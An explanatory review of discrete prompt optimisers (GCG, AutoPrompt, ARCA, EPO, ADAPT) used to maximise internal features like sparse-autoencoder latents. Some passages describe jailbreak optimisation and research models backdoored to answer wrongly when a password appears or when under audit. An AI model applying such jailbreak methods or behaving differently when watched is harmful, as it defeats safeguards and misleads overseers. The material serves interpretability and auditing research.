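# Comparing discrete prompt optimisers at driving a target language model activation

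## The task: a prompt that strongly activates one feature

A discrete prompt optimiser is an algorithm that searches over sequences of tokens (words and word fragments) for a prompt that produces a chosen result. Most of these algorithms originated in jailbreak optimisation, where the goal is to make a safety-trained model begin answering a request it would normally refuse. The goal can also be a high value inside the model, on one neuron or along one learned direction. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, look for prompts that produce unusually high values because these prompts are clues to what the neuron or direction represents.

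The idea comes from feature visualisation in computer vision, which adjusts an image's pixels in small steps until a chosen neuron responds strongly. Tokens are discrete, so a prompt cannot be adjusted in the same way. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) instead adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a jailbreak algorithm that replaces one token at a time. The adapted version, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), also favours text that a language model rates as probable. A few later studies have applied other jailbreak optimisers to internal features, all in fairly small open models. There is therefore little direct evidence about which optimiser suits the task, and the much larger jailbreak literature measures something other than feature activation.

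The standard alternative to an optimiser is to run the model over a large corpus and keep the passages on which the feature responds most. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) formalises this as choosing the K text spans with the largest total response. One scan can serve thousands of features, but it finds only text that the corpus contains. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to "for example" and to "i.e.". Their optimiser found that combining them, as in "i.e. for example", excites the neuron more than either does alone, and that the misspelling "exmaple" also excites it. A scan would need a very large corpus to find either input.

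### Tokens, passes and features

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, and the running sum is called the residual stream. In the models considered here, information flows only from left to right, so the vector at position 4 depends only on tokens 1 to 4.

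A forward pass is one run of this computation, from the tokens to the number of interest. A backward pass starts from that number and applies the chain rule back through the layers to get its derivative with respect to every input. A single backward pass is enough to predict how the number would change under each possible token replacement. The prediction is rough because a derivative describes very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one.

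A feature is the internal quantity the search is meant to increase, and its activation is its value on a given prompt. Interpretability papers also use "activation" for the whole vector at a position, as does the glossary in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), which uses "latent activation" for the single number.

Researchers have optimised prompts for three kinds of feature. The simplest is a neuron, one unit in a layer's feed-forward block. Neurons are easy to specify but often hard to interpret, because many respond to unrelated things. The "example" neuron in layer 10 of the open model Pythia-12B behaves consistently only above an activation of about 5. Below that, Thompson and colleagues found many prompts with no link to examples. A neuron in layer 3 showed no clear pattern even at its highest activations. It responded to component words such as "nodal" and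 "subsystem", to numbered list items, and to the word "depending".

A direction is a vector $v$ in the same space as the residual stream, and its activation is the dot product $v \cdot x$ with the residual stream vector $x$. Directions can be arbitrary, such as the 50 that Thompson and colleagues drew at random for each of seven layers to measure how far a prompt can push the residual stream. They can also be trained to represent a concept. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to detect text suggesting that a model was under audit, then used the probe's direction as the target.

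The target in most of the recent work is a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The motivation is a hypothesis called superposition, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises: models represent more features than a layer has dimensions, as overlapping directions, so that any one neuron takes part in several. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite each vector $x$ as a combination of a few active directions out of many. Its encoder computes, for latent $i$,

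$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds $x$ from the latents that remain above zero. A widely used SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 16,384 latents for a vector of 2,304 numbers. It uses a variant of ReLU called JumpReLU, which also sets to zero any value below a learned threshold. Nobody specifies beforehand what the latents should stand for. As Google DeepMind (2024) explains, researchers look for the meaning afterwards, in the texts on which a latent fires.

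When a latent is off, its activation and gradient are both exactly zero, so an optimiser can't detect small improvements. The value inside the brackets of the encoder formula still varies, so the optimiser can maximise that instead. Graham and colleagues report negative activations, which are impossible after ReLU, so they presumably used the value before it.

### The objective, and where to read it

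Write $V$ for the vocabulary and $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens. The task is to find

$$t^* = \arg\max_{t \in V^n} f(t).$$

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software framework that collects optimisers from several fields, defines the general problem as finding a string that minimises a loss when placed at a fixed position in a template. In activation maximisation, the loss is $-f(t)$ and the template can be empty. In a jailbreak, the loss is usually the negative log-probability that the model assigns to a chosen opening of its response. The search algorithm can stay the same when the loss changes, so jailbreak optimisers are easy to reuse for activation maximisation, but they may not work equally well.

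The notation $f(t)$ hides a decision. A feature has a value at every position, $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and something has to turn these into one number. Three readouts are in use:

$$f_{\text{last}} = a_n, \qquad f_{\text{max}} = \max_i a_i, \qquad f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i.$$

Suppose there are three ten-token prompts. Prompt A has an activation of 50 on its last token and zero elsewhere, prompt B has 50 on its fourth token and zero elsewhere, and prompt C has 12 on every token. The last-token readout gives 50, 0 and 12 for A, B and C. The maximum gives 50, 50 and 12. The mean gives 5, 5 and 12, so C is the best prompt only under the mean.

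*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) measures the activation at the last token, so the whole prompt serves as context for the measured position. This causes problems for methods that build prompts by appending tokens, because each new token becomes the one measured. The paper's hypothetical example is a latent that fires only on the token "foo". An append-only search ends up with "foo foo foo", when it would do better to improve the words before a single "foo".

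If the score is the maximum activation over all positions, the peak can occur at any token. Later tokens cannot affect it, so swapping them changes the score only if a swap creates a higher peak. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) trained SAEs on ten models and found that in Llama-3.1-8B a group of 62 latents fires almost exclusively on the marker that opens every sequence. Nothing precedes that marker, so its value is the same for every prompt, and including it in the maximum for such a latent can leave the search with a constant score. Skipping the first position is the obvious remedy, though perhaps not a complete one. Leaving it out reduced the share of variance along the single direction dominated by massive activations from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

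The mean favours prompts that activate the feature throughout. It suits features that stay on through a passage, such as one that detects French, and gives low scores to features that respond sharply to a single token. Graham and colleagues call these two types global and local.

Graham and colleagues ran GCG and EPO on 102 latents of Gemma 2 2B with two readouts, the maximum and the mean activation. They used each readout as both target and score, and counted only prompts within a set range of fluency. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of the latents compared under the maximum, but on only 29.6% under the mean. The readout may not explain the entire reversal, because the number of latents for which GCG produced any prompt fluent enough to count also changed, from 80 under the maximum to 98 under the mean. Still, a ranking of optimisers under one readout is poor evidence of their ranking under another.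 Graham and colleagues preferred the maximum, in part because the public reference data list passages by their maximum activation.

Work outside prompt optimisation suggests the same sensitivity. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared last-token and mean readouts of SAE latents in Gemma-3-27B. Both readouts ranked the experimental conditions in the same order, but only the last-token readout separated them cleanly from their baselines. Thompson and colleagues write the feature as $f(t)$ without specifying a position, which makes their figures harder to compare with the others.

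### How large the search is

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The number of ten-token prompts is therefore

$$256{,}000^{10} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{54},$$

and exhaustive search is out of the question. The neighbourhood of any one prompt is far smaller. Replacing the token at one of ten positions with any of the other 255,999 gives about 2.56 million prompts, which a determined researcher could score in full, once. Changing two tokens together gives about 2.9 trillion.

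These numbers explain why nearly all the optimisers work by swapping tokens, and also how they get stuck. A prompt can be a local optimum, meaning no single allowed edit improves it, even when a much better prompt is two edits away. Thompson and colleagues describe a common case in which an important word consists of two tokens, and swapping in either one alone makes the text less fluent without necessarily raising the activation. SAE latents can be even harder to activate. Cardoso and colleagues compare the search for a rare, local latent to looking for a needle in a haystack, because the pattern may be one vocabulary entry and nearly every other token is equally useless.

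Even the 2.56 million neighbours are too many to score at every step, so much of the difference between optimisers is in which neighbours they score. GCG in its original jailbreak configuration scores 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, which is a tenth of the number of neighbours of one ten-token prompt.

### The loop that optimisers share

Underneath, the algorithms have the same skeleton:

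1. Start from one prompt or several, made of random tokens, corpus text or text that a model has generated.
2. Propose candidates, usually by editing the current prompts.
3. Score each candidate with a forward pass.
4. Keep the best one, or a population of good ones.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Ben-Tov and Sharif include a deliberately naive optimiser as a coding example. At each step it draws 512 random prompts and keeps the best found so far. The draws don't depend on earlier results, so 500 steps amount to 256,000 independent random guesses. Real optimisers improve on this by basing their proposals on what has already scored well.

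Discrete prompt optimisers fall into three families according to how they propose candidate prompts. Gradient-guided search runs a backward pass and uses the gradient estimate to shortlist promising token swaps. Gradient-free search needs only forward passes, and it changes tokens at random, recombines good prompts or samples new tokens from the model's own next-token predictions. A language-model proposer writes or rewrites whole prompts, often using examples that scored well.

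Some optimisers combine gradient-based and gradient-free steps. ADAPT, which Cardoso and colleagues introduce, builds its starting prompts without gradients and then alternates between gradient-guided swaps and swaps sampled from the model's predictions. Other methods optimise the token vectors as if they were continuous and convert the result back into tokens. Thompson and colleagues avoided this approach because earlier attempts had lost much of the activation in the conversion.

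### Scoring a result

A raw activation of 50 means little by itself. Cardoso and colleagues found that latents in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B typically reach much higher values on ordinary text than latents in the early layers, so averaging raw activations would let the late layers decide the comparison. Both they and Graham and colleagues divide by the dataset maximum, the highest activation found in a text corpus:

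$$\text{activation ratio} = \frac{f(t)}{\text{dataset maximum}}.$$

Cardoso and colleagues also rank the optimised prompt against the 15 strongest dataset examples, after removing duplicates. The rank runs from 1, where the prompt activates the feature more strongly than every example, to 16, where it activates the feature more strongly than none of them.

Suppose the dataset maximum is 40 and the optimised prompt reaches 50. The ratio is then 50/40 = 1.25 and the rank is 1. If the prompt reached only 34, and the strongest dataset examples stood at 40, 38, 37, 35 and 33, the ratio would be 0.85 and the rank 5. The rank is 1 whether a prompt barely beats the dataset maximum or triples it. The ratio captures that difference, but a feature with a very small dataset maximum may produce a very large ratio and pull up an average. Graham and colleagues report ratios above 27 on individual latents.

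For random directions, Thompson and colleagues used a z-score instead. They ran 1,024 prompts of random tokens, took the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activation over those prompts, and computed

$$z = \frac{f(t) - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The z-score corrects for some directions being much easier to align with than others. It also shows how little random sampling achieves, since a normally distributed score lands 7.5 standard deviations above its mean only once in trillions of draws. The z-score works poorly for SAE latents. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, lists one in Gemma 2 2B that fires on 0.024% of tokens. If random tokens activated it as often as ordinary text does, it would fire at the last token of about one random prompt in 4,000. In most samples of 1,024 prompts, every activation would be zero, so $\sigma$ would be zero too.

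Both head-to-head studies compare two optimisers across many features by win rate, the percentage of features on which one optimiser's best prompt reaches a higher activation than the other's. A slightly higher activation counts as much as one ten times higher. But the win rate doesn't depend on the dataset maximum, because both prompts' activations are divided by it.

None of these scores registers whether the prompt is readable. For that, the usual measure is cross-entropy, the average surprise of a language model at the prompt's tokens:

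$$\mathrm{CE}(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Lower cross-entropy means more predictable text. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token slices of the Pile, a large open text collection, and found a mean of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treat anything below 6 as within the range of natural text. Graham and colleagues accept values from 3 to 9, with a floor because very low cross-entropy often signals one repeated word. Their ceiling is generous, since a cross-entropy of 9 means that the model gave the average token a probability of about one in 8,000, against one in 400 at a cross-entropy of 6. Five annotators rated 80 of their texts for fluency, and texts with lower cross-entropy tended to be rated more fluent (a rank correlation of 0.94). However, those texts came from a story-editing task, and prompts optimised for a latent can look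 much stranger. Some optimisers include cross-entropy in the objective as a penalty, which usually lowers the activation they achieve.

High activation is useful only if the prompt also shows what the latent responds to. Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters, one of them an author, to grade how clearly optimised prompts showed the pattern behind each latent. For prompts from GCG, higher activation correlated with better grades (0.645), and the vast majority of prompts with a ratio above 1 were interpretable. This is decent support for using the ratio as a proxy for interpretability, though it comes from 60 latents of one model.

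### The dataset maximum as a reference

The activation ratio's weakness is that its denominator, the dataset maximum, depends on how much text is scanned. Scanning more text can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the same prompt can get a lower ratio on a larger corpus. In the example above, if a longer scan had found a passage with an activation of 60, the ratio would have dropped from 1.25 to 0.83 and the prompt would no longer have ranked first.

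Studies that optimise prompts for internal features have used reference corpora of roughly 3 million to 500 million tokens. Thompson and colleagues used 500 million tokens of the Pile for the "example" neuron and 100 million for random directions. The two head-to-head studies on SAE latents take their references from Neuronpedia, where a typical page for Gemma 2 2B is based on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. Another page for the same model, covering a different kind of latent, uses only 2.1 million. Exceeding the highest activation in 4.7 million tokens is a much weaker result than exceeding the highest in 500 million, especially for rare latents. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire only about five times in the smaller corpus.

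Passage length also affects how many latents fire in the scan. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) collected activations over 10 million tokens for an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Gemma 2 9B. With passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the latents never fired, compared with 5% for passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE. A latent that never fires in the scan has a dataset maximum of zero, so its activation ratio is undefined.

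The numerator and denominator must also be measured the same way. By definition, no dataset example can have a ratio above 1, yet Graham and colleagues list one at 35.38. The stored maximum evidently did not match the value they got when they reran the passage, perhaps because the surrounding text or the scaling differed. Rescoring the reference passages with the same code, readout and opening marker as the optimised prompts would remove that source of error, but ratios from different corpora would still not be comparable.

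## Gradient-guided token swaps: AutoPrompt, ARCA and GCG

AutoPrompt, ARCA and GCG all use a gradient to estimate how much each of the millions of possible token swaps would raise the objective, then run the model on a few promising ones to get their true scores. They differ in where they compute the gradient, which positions they consider and how they choose the swaps to run. Only GCG has been tested on internal features, so the other two have to be judged by how they work and by tests on model outputs.

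### The gradient estimate

The estimate comes from work on fooling text classifiers. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) looked for single-character changes that would make a classifier mislabel a text. In one example, replacing the last letter of "mood" with "P" changed the classifier's label for a news story about Soweto from World to Science and Technology. Testing every possible change would take a forward pass for each, so HotFlip estimates all their effects from one forward pass and one backward pass.

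The same reasoning works for tokens and activations. Suppose the prompt $t$ has token $u$ at position $i$, and let $e_u$ be the vector, or embedding, that the model looks up for $u$. Swapping $u$ for $v$ changes the input at that position from $e_u$ to $e_v$ and leaves every other input alone. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the activation $f$ with respect to the embedding at position $i$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the current prompt gives

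$$f(t \text{ with } v \text{ at } i) \approx f(t) + (e_v - e_u) \cdot g_i,$$

so the predicted gain from the swap is

$$\hat{\Delta}_i(v) = (e_v - e_u) \cdot g_i,$$

the new embedding minus the old embedding, dotted with the gradient.

Papers on these methods often write the estimate with one-hot vectors instead. A token's one-hot vector has a 1 at that token's number and 0 everywhere else, and multiplying it by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative of $f$ with respect to entry $v$ of the one-hot vector is $e_v \cdot g_i$. The predicted gain is therefore the derivative for the new token's entry minus the derivative for the old token's entry, which is how Ebrahimi and colleagues express it.

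The term $e_u \cdot g_i$ is the same for every replacement at position $i$. An algorithm that only ranks replacements within one position can drop it, as AutoPrompt and GCG do. HotFlip compares changes across positions, so it has to keep the term.

A small example shows how the estimate can fail. Take two-dimensional embeddings and a feature

$$f(x) = x_1(x_2 + 1).$$

The current token is at $(1, 0)$, where the activation is 1. The gradient is $(x_2 + 1, x_1) = (1, 1)$, so the predicted gain is the sum of the changes in the two coordinates.

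| New token | Change in embedding | Predicted gain | New activation | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | +1.5 | 3 | +2 |
| (−1, 3) | (−2, 3) | +1 | −4 | −5 |
| (−2, −2) | (−3, −2) | −5 | 2 | +1 |

The estimate is roughly right for the first token but has the wrong sign for the other two. For this function, the error equals the product of the two coordinate changes, which is 0.5, −6 and 6 for the three tokens respectively.

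The two wrong signs have different consequences. An optimiser that runs the model on its shortlist will try $(-1, 3)$ and discard it when the activation drops, wasting one forward pass. It may never try $(-2, -2)$, which would have raised the activation, because the low estimate keeps that token off the shortlist.

HotFlip ranks changes by the estimate alone. To combine several changes, it uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step. It recomputes the gradient after each change and ranks each sequence of changes by the sum of their estimates. AutoPrompt, ARCA and GCG all add the exact check.

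### AutoPrompt: one position at a time

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, wanted to find out what masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words, know without further training. They added a few "trigger" tokens to an input such as a film review, then searched for triggers that led the model to fill a blank with a word matching the correct label. With an activation as the objective, one step goes as follows:

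1. Choose one position in the prompt.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass, and estimate the gain from every vocabulary token at that position.
3. Shortlist the $k$ tokens with the highest estimates.
4. Run the model on the $k$ prompts that result from swapping in each one.
5. Keep the prompt with the highest true activation and continue from there.

Shin and colleagues tried shortlists of 10 and 100 tokens for their sentiment task. They point out that the dot products used for the estimates take as many multiplications as the model's output layer, so building the shortlist takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass. Most of the compute goes to the $k$ forward passes that follow.

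AutoPrompt needed triggers that worked across a whole dataset, so it built each shortlist on one batch of examples, scored it on another and chose the final prompt on held-out data. These steps are unnecessary when the target is an activation, because a feature has a single, repeatable value for each prompt.

AutoPrompt can waste steps because it picks a position before testing whether any swap there will help. Suppose a latent fires on one particular word and the search reads the activation at the last of ten tokens. Only a swap at that last position can put the word there. An AutoPrompt search that visits the positions in turn would spend nine out of ten steps adjusting the context for a word that might not be there yet.

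### ARCA: averaged gradients and an exact term

ARCA, short for Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent, comes from Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. They wanted to uncover bad behaviour without specifying the exact words in advance, for example a harmless-looking prompt that GPT-2 completes with a toxic phrase. ARCA therefore searches over the prompt $x$ and the output $o$ together, maximising

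$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x),$$

where $\phi$ scores the pair for the behaviour of interest, $p(o \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces $o$ after $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Like AutoPrompt, it updates one token at a time, shortlists replacements with an estimate and scores the shortlist exactly. It makes the estimate in a different way.

AutoPrompt takes its gradient at the current token. ARCA instead puts $m$ random tokens $v_1, \dots, v_m$ into the position one after another, computes the gradient for each, and ranks every possible replacement $v$ by its dot product with the average:

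$$s(v) = e_v \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} g_i(v_j),$$

where $g_i(v_j)$ is the gradient when $v_j$ occupies position $i$. Jones and colleagues used 32 random tokens, which they could process as a single batch. Their reasoning is that a first-order approximation gets worse with distance, so an average over many points should describe the whole vocabulary better than the slope at one point.

The toy feature shows how this can help. The gradients at the three candidate tokens are $(1.5, 2)$, $(4, -1)$ and $(-1, -2)$, with an average of about $(1.5, -0.33)$. Ranking by the average gives the true order, with scores of 2.83 for $(2, 0.5)$, −2.33 for $(-2, -2)$ and −2.5 for $(-1, 3)$. A shortlist of two would then include the token that the ordinary estimate missed. But the result depends on which tokens are drawn. Using the gradient at $(2, 0.5)$ alone would rank $(-1, 3)$ first, although it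 is the worst of the three.

ARCA's other change concerns the output tokens. The probability of an output is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The gradient at an output token captures how that token affects the ones after it, but not how likely the token itself was. At the last output token, the gradient of $\log p(o \mid x)$ is zero because nothing follows. ARCA therefore uses one forward pass to get the exact probability of every possible token at the position, and uses the averaged gradient only for the remaining terms of the objective.

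An activation target has no output string to search over, so the objective becomes $f(t)$ and ARCA updates only prompt tokens. The exact term disappears, since Jones and colleagues' pseudocode already sets it to zero for prompt tokens. This leaves the formula for $s(v)$ above, with the gradients taken from $f$, so ARCA on an activation target is AutoPrompt with an averaged gradient.

Jones and colleagues ran one set of experiments that isolates the effect of averaging gradients. They fixed the output and searched only for a prompt that would produce it, so the exact term did not affect the ranking. ARCA and AutoPrompt each scored 32 candidates per update and ran for at most 50 iterations. For three-token toxic outputs from GPT-2, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs on average and AutoPrompt in 29%, counting only outputs that some optimiser produced in at least one run. For the names of US senators,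 the success rates were 72% and 58%. Averaging helped in both cases, though ARCA used 32 gradients per update and AutoPrompt used one.

When the algorithms had to find a non-toxic prompt and a toxic output together, ARCA reliably found examples and AutoPrompt found none. Jones and colleagues credit ARCA's exact term for this advantage. That term drops out when the target is an activation, so the result gives no reason to prefer ARCA for activations.

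ARCA's exact term would have a new use if the objective included a cross-entropy penalty for fluency. This penalty includes the surprise of each prompt token given the tokens before it, and one forward pass gives that surprise for every possible token at a position. An optimiser could compute this part exactly and use the gradient to estimate the activation and the surprise of later tokens. This would extend ARCA, because the published algorithm does not do this for prompt tokens.

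### GCG: all positions at once

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed Greedy Coordinate Gradient for jailbreaks and describe it as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. On an activation target, with the settings that Cardoso and colleagues used for ten-token prompts, one step looks like this:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient at all ten positions.
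2. At each position, shortlist the 512 tokens with the highest estimates, for a pool of 5,120 swaps.
3. Draw 32 candidates, each by picking a position at random and then a token at random from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 32.
5. Replace the current prompt with the candidate that has the highest activation.

In Zou and colleagues' pseudocode, the last step selects the best candidate without comparing it to the current prompt. If all 32 swaps lower the activation, the search accepts the one that lowers it least.

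GCG's seemingly minor difference from AutoPrompt had a large effect on the task GCG was designed for. With the same number of candidates per step, GCG made the model produce an exact target string in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. Zou and colleagues attribute the gap to considering every position at each step. They were optimising the probability of an output string, though, and none of the main studies of internal features has repeated the comparison. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO, which reduces to GCG when the population has one member and there is no fluency penalty. Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG, EPO, ADAPT and a gradient-free method called BEAST. Graham and colleagues cite AutoPrompt and ARCA as earlier work, but the gradient-guided methods they ran were GCG and variants of EPO.

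The comparison could well have a different result for activations, because the two algorithms use their forward passes differently. With 32 passes each, AutoPrompt would score the 32 highest-ranked tokens at a single position. GCG would spread its 32 swaps across positions, drawing evenly from a shortlist of 512 tokens at each, so only about two swaps would use a token ranked in the top 32 for its position. Whether covering more positions helps GCG more than testing fewer top-ranked tokens hurts it depends on how much better those tokens actually are.

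| | HotFlip | AutoPrompt | ARCA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient taken at | Current token | Current token | Random substitutes, averaged | Current token |
| Positions considered per step | All | One | One | All |
| Choice of swaps to score exactly | None; the estimate decides | Top $k$ | Top $k$ | Random draw from the top $k$ at every position |
| Original task | Fooling a classifier | Eliciting knowledge | Auditing prompts and outputs | Jailbreaking |

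Zou and colleagues suggest that a version of ARCA covering all positions might improve on GCG. With ten positions and 32 random tokens at each, the obvious implementation would need gradients for 320 modified prompts at every step, whereas GCG needs one gradient for the current prompt. For activations, running AutoPrompt and the simplified ARCA should come first because it takes less compute. *TROPT*, the framework by Ben-Tov and Sharif, would make part of this easy, since it includes HotFlip and GCG and its documentation shows how to write a loss for activations along a chosen direction.

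The GCG used in the activation studies may also differ from the original. Cardoso and colleagues write that they select a random position and then sample replacements to generate the candidates. This matches Zou and colleagues' algorithm if they select a new position for each candidate. If all 32 candidates in a step share one position, their version lacks the change that distinguishes GCG from AutoPrompt. Anyone reproducing their results would need to check the code to see which version they used.

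### Features with no gradient

All these algorithms need a nonzero gradient, which an inactive SAE latent doesn't supply. A rare latent will be inactive on almost any random starting prompt. Every swap at every position then gets an estimate of exactly zero, and the shortlist becomes an arbitrary choice among 256,000 tied tokens. The exact scores don't help either, because nearly all the candidates will also leave the latent inactive. GCG becomes a compute-heavy way to try random tokens until one activates the latent.

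The usual solution is to maximise the pre-activation $z = w \cdot x + b$, which the encoder computes before applying its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a swap would raise $z$ from 2 to 4. The activation stays at zero, but the increase in $z$ shows that the swap brings the latent closer to firing. Above the threshold, the activation equals the pre-activation, so with a last-token or maximum readout, the prompt with the highest pre-activation also has the highest activation, provided the latent can fire at all.

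The offset $b$ is the same for every prompt, so an optimiser can leave it out and maximise the plain dot product $w \cdot x$. It should take $w$ from the encoder, because the decoder's direction for the same latent is generally different, and the prompt that maximises one need not maximise the other. Another option is to keep the ReLU and add a constant inside it, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(z + c)$. With $c = 10$, the gradient is nonzero when $z$ is above −10. The floor at zero is useful when the objective combines several latents, because it stops a very negative value for one latent from dominating the total.

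With a mean readout, maximising the pre-activation is no longer a safe substitute for maximising the activation. Suppose the threshold is still 5 and there are two ten-token prompts. The first has $z = 50$ on one token and −10 on the other nine, so its mean activation is 5 and its mean pre-activation is −4. The second has $z = 4$ on every token, so the latent never fires, but its mean pre-activation is 4. A search over mean pre-activations would choose the second prompt. Graham and colleagues seem to have used pre-activations, so this may have affected their results for the mean, where normalised scores for fluent prompts range from −237 to 651. There is weaker evidence that Cardoso and colleagues did the same. Their formula for a latent's difficulty cuts off negative values, which would be unnecessary for activations that can't fall below zero.

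With the maximum readout, tokens after the peak have no gradient. GCG picks positions evenly, so if the peak is at the fourth of ten tokens, about 60% of its candidates would be arbitrary swaps after the peak. A search could waste fewer candidates by choosing positions up to the peak more often.

A feature can also lack a useful gradient because it needs two things at once. Suppose $f = ab$, where one token determines $a$ and another determines $b$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $b$, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is $a$, so both derivatives are zero when $a$ and $b$ are zero. No single swap then looks promising, even though the right pair of swaps would score highly.

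Graham and colleagues found a version of this problem with model outputs. They trained three models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared in the prompt, then ran EPO and GCG to raise the probability of wrong answers. EPO recovered the password "flower" in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any signal until the complete password is present.

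Internal targets can supply the missing signal. On a model that gave wrong answers when it appeared to be under audit, EPO found no convincing triggers when it optimised the outputs. When it optimised the direction of the audit probe instead, the prompts it found made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases. The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on examples of the triggers the search was supposed to find. Still, the result suggests that a graded internal feature can be a much easier target than the behaviour it leads to.

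### How accurate the estimate is on SAE latents

Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate directly on 50 latents, sampled from every layer they studied in Gemma 2 2B. They had already run GCG from six starting prompts for each latent, and from these they took the runs with the highest and lowest final activations. At every prompt in the selected runs, they generated 128 new swaps and recorded which ones raised the activation.

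Half of the swaps came from the gradient shortlist, widened to the top 1,024 tokens for the test. The other half were logit swaps, which drew new tokens from the most probable next tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The search didn't adopt any of the new prompts, so both methods modified the same sequence. If the test covered all 50 steps of each run, it included 320,000 swaps from each method.

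The improvements were spread almost evenly over the shortlist's 1,024 ranks, so a token near the bottom was about as likely to help as one near the top. If the estimate were accurate, most improvements would have come from the top ranks. The highest ranks did, however, account for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the estimate is noisy but occasionally picks out an exceptionally good swap.

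The even spread is weaker evidence against the gradient estimate than it seems, because the top 1,024 tokens are only 0.4% of the vocabulary. The test therefore compares very highly ranked tokens with slightly less highly ranked ones. In a further experiment with tokens drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among tokens with better gradient ranks. The estimate can evidently separate good regions of the vocabulary from bad ones, even if it orders the top tokens poorly.

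The logit swaps showed a different weakness. Many of the improving tokens ranked near the top by gradient, and the middle ranks contributed fairly evenly, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked at the very bottom. Like $(-2, -2)$ in the toy example, swaps to these tokens raise the activation although the gradient predicts the opposite, so GCG would never have tried them.

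Cardoso and colleagues take the second cluster as a sign that the estimate systematically undervalues certain tokens. They may be right, but the cluster's size is weak evidence. Language models predict punctuation very often, so it makes up a large share of the logit swaps whether or not it tends to help. Showing a bias would require dividing the number of improvements at each rank by the number of swaps tried there. The other two experiments don't have this problem because they sampled evenly across the ranks they covered.

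GCG keeps only the best candidate at each step, so one large gain among the candidates helps more than many small ones. The large gains cluster at the top ranks, so drawing evenly from 512 tokens may be wasteful. Favouring the highest ranks might raise the activation faster, but the search might also get stuck sooner because it would keep trying the same few tokens. ADAPT's logit swaps address the other weakness by also trying tokens with poor estimates.

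The test is limited because its prompts all came from GCG runs, and another optimiser would have visited different ones. The results also pool latents from early and late layers. In the same study, GCG did worse relative to BEAST in the last layers, as expected if the estimate gets less accurate as more layers separate the tokens from the feature. A breakdown by layer would settle whether that is the reason.

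Another likely source of error is interference between latents, since their directions overlap. Cardoso and colleagues note that this interference matters most at low activations. When a prompt contains nothing that the target latent responds to, a small rise in the latent's pre-activation may only mean that some overlapping latent has become more active. The gradient would then point towards the wrong concept. This could make the estimate least reliable at the start of a search, when an accurate estimate would help most, although the experiment didn't compare early and late steps.

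Jailbreak results also suggest that much of GCG's success comes from exact scoring. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that RAL, an optimiser that uses random numbers in place of the gradient, roughly matched GCG on jailbreaks. Making the same substitution when targeting SAE latents would be a simple way to measure how much the gradient contributes there.

### Continuous relaxation

Some methods avoid token swaps and optimise a continuous input instead. One version replaces the token at each position with a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The model then receives a weighted average of token embeddings, which gradient ascent can adjust in small steps. A technique called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities and applies a softmax,

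$$\pi_v = \frac{\exp((\log p_v + \gamma_v)/\tau)}{\sum_{v'} \exp((\log p_{v'} + \gamma_{v'})/\tau)},$$

where $p_v$ is the current probability of token $v$, $\gamma_v$ is the noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the input resembles a real prompt while remaining differentiable. GBDA, an attack on text classifiers that Jones and colleagues used as a baseline, works this way. At the end it takes the most probable token at each position.

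PEZ, another relaxation method, keeps a freely adjustable vector at each position. At every step it finds the real token embedding nearest to each vector, computes the gradient at those embeddings, and applies the update to the adjustable vectors. The gradient is therefore always computed on a prompt made of real tokens. However, the vectors can move for many steps before the nearest token changes, and the new token may be a poor one.

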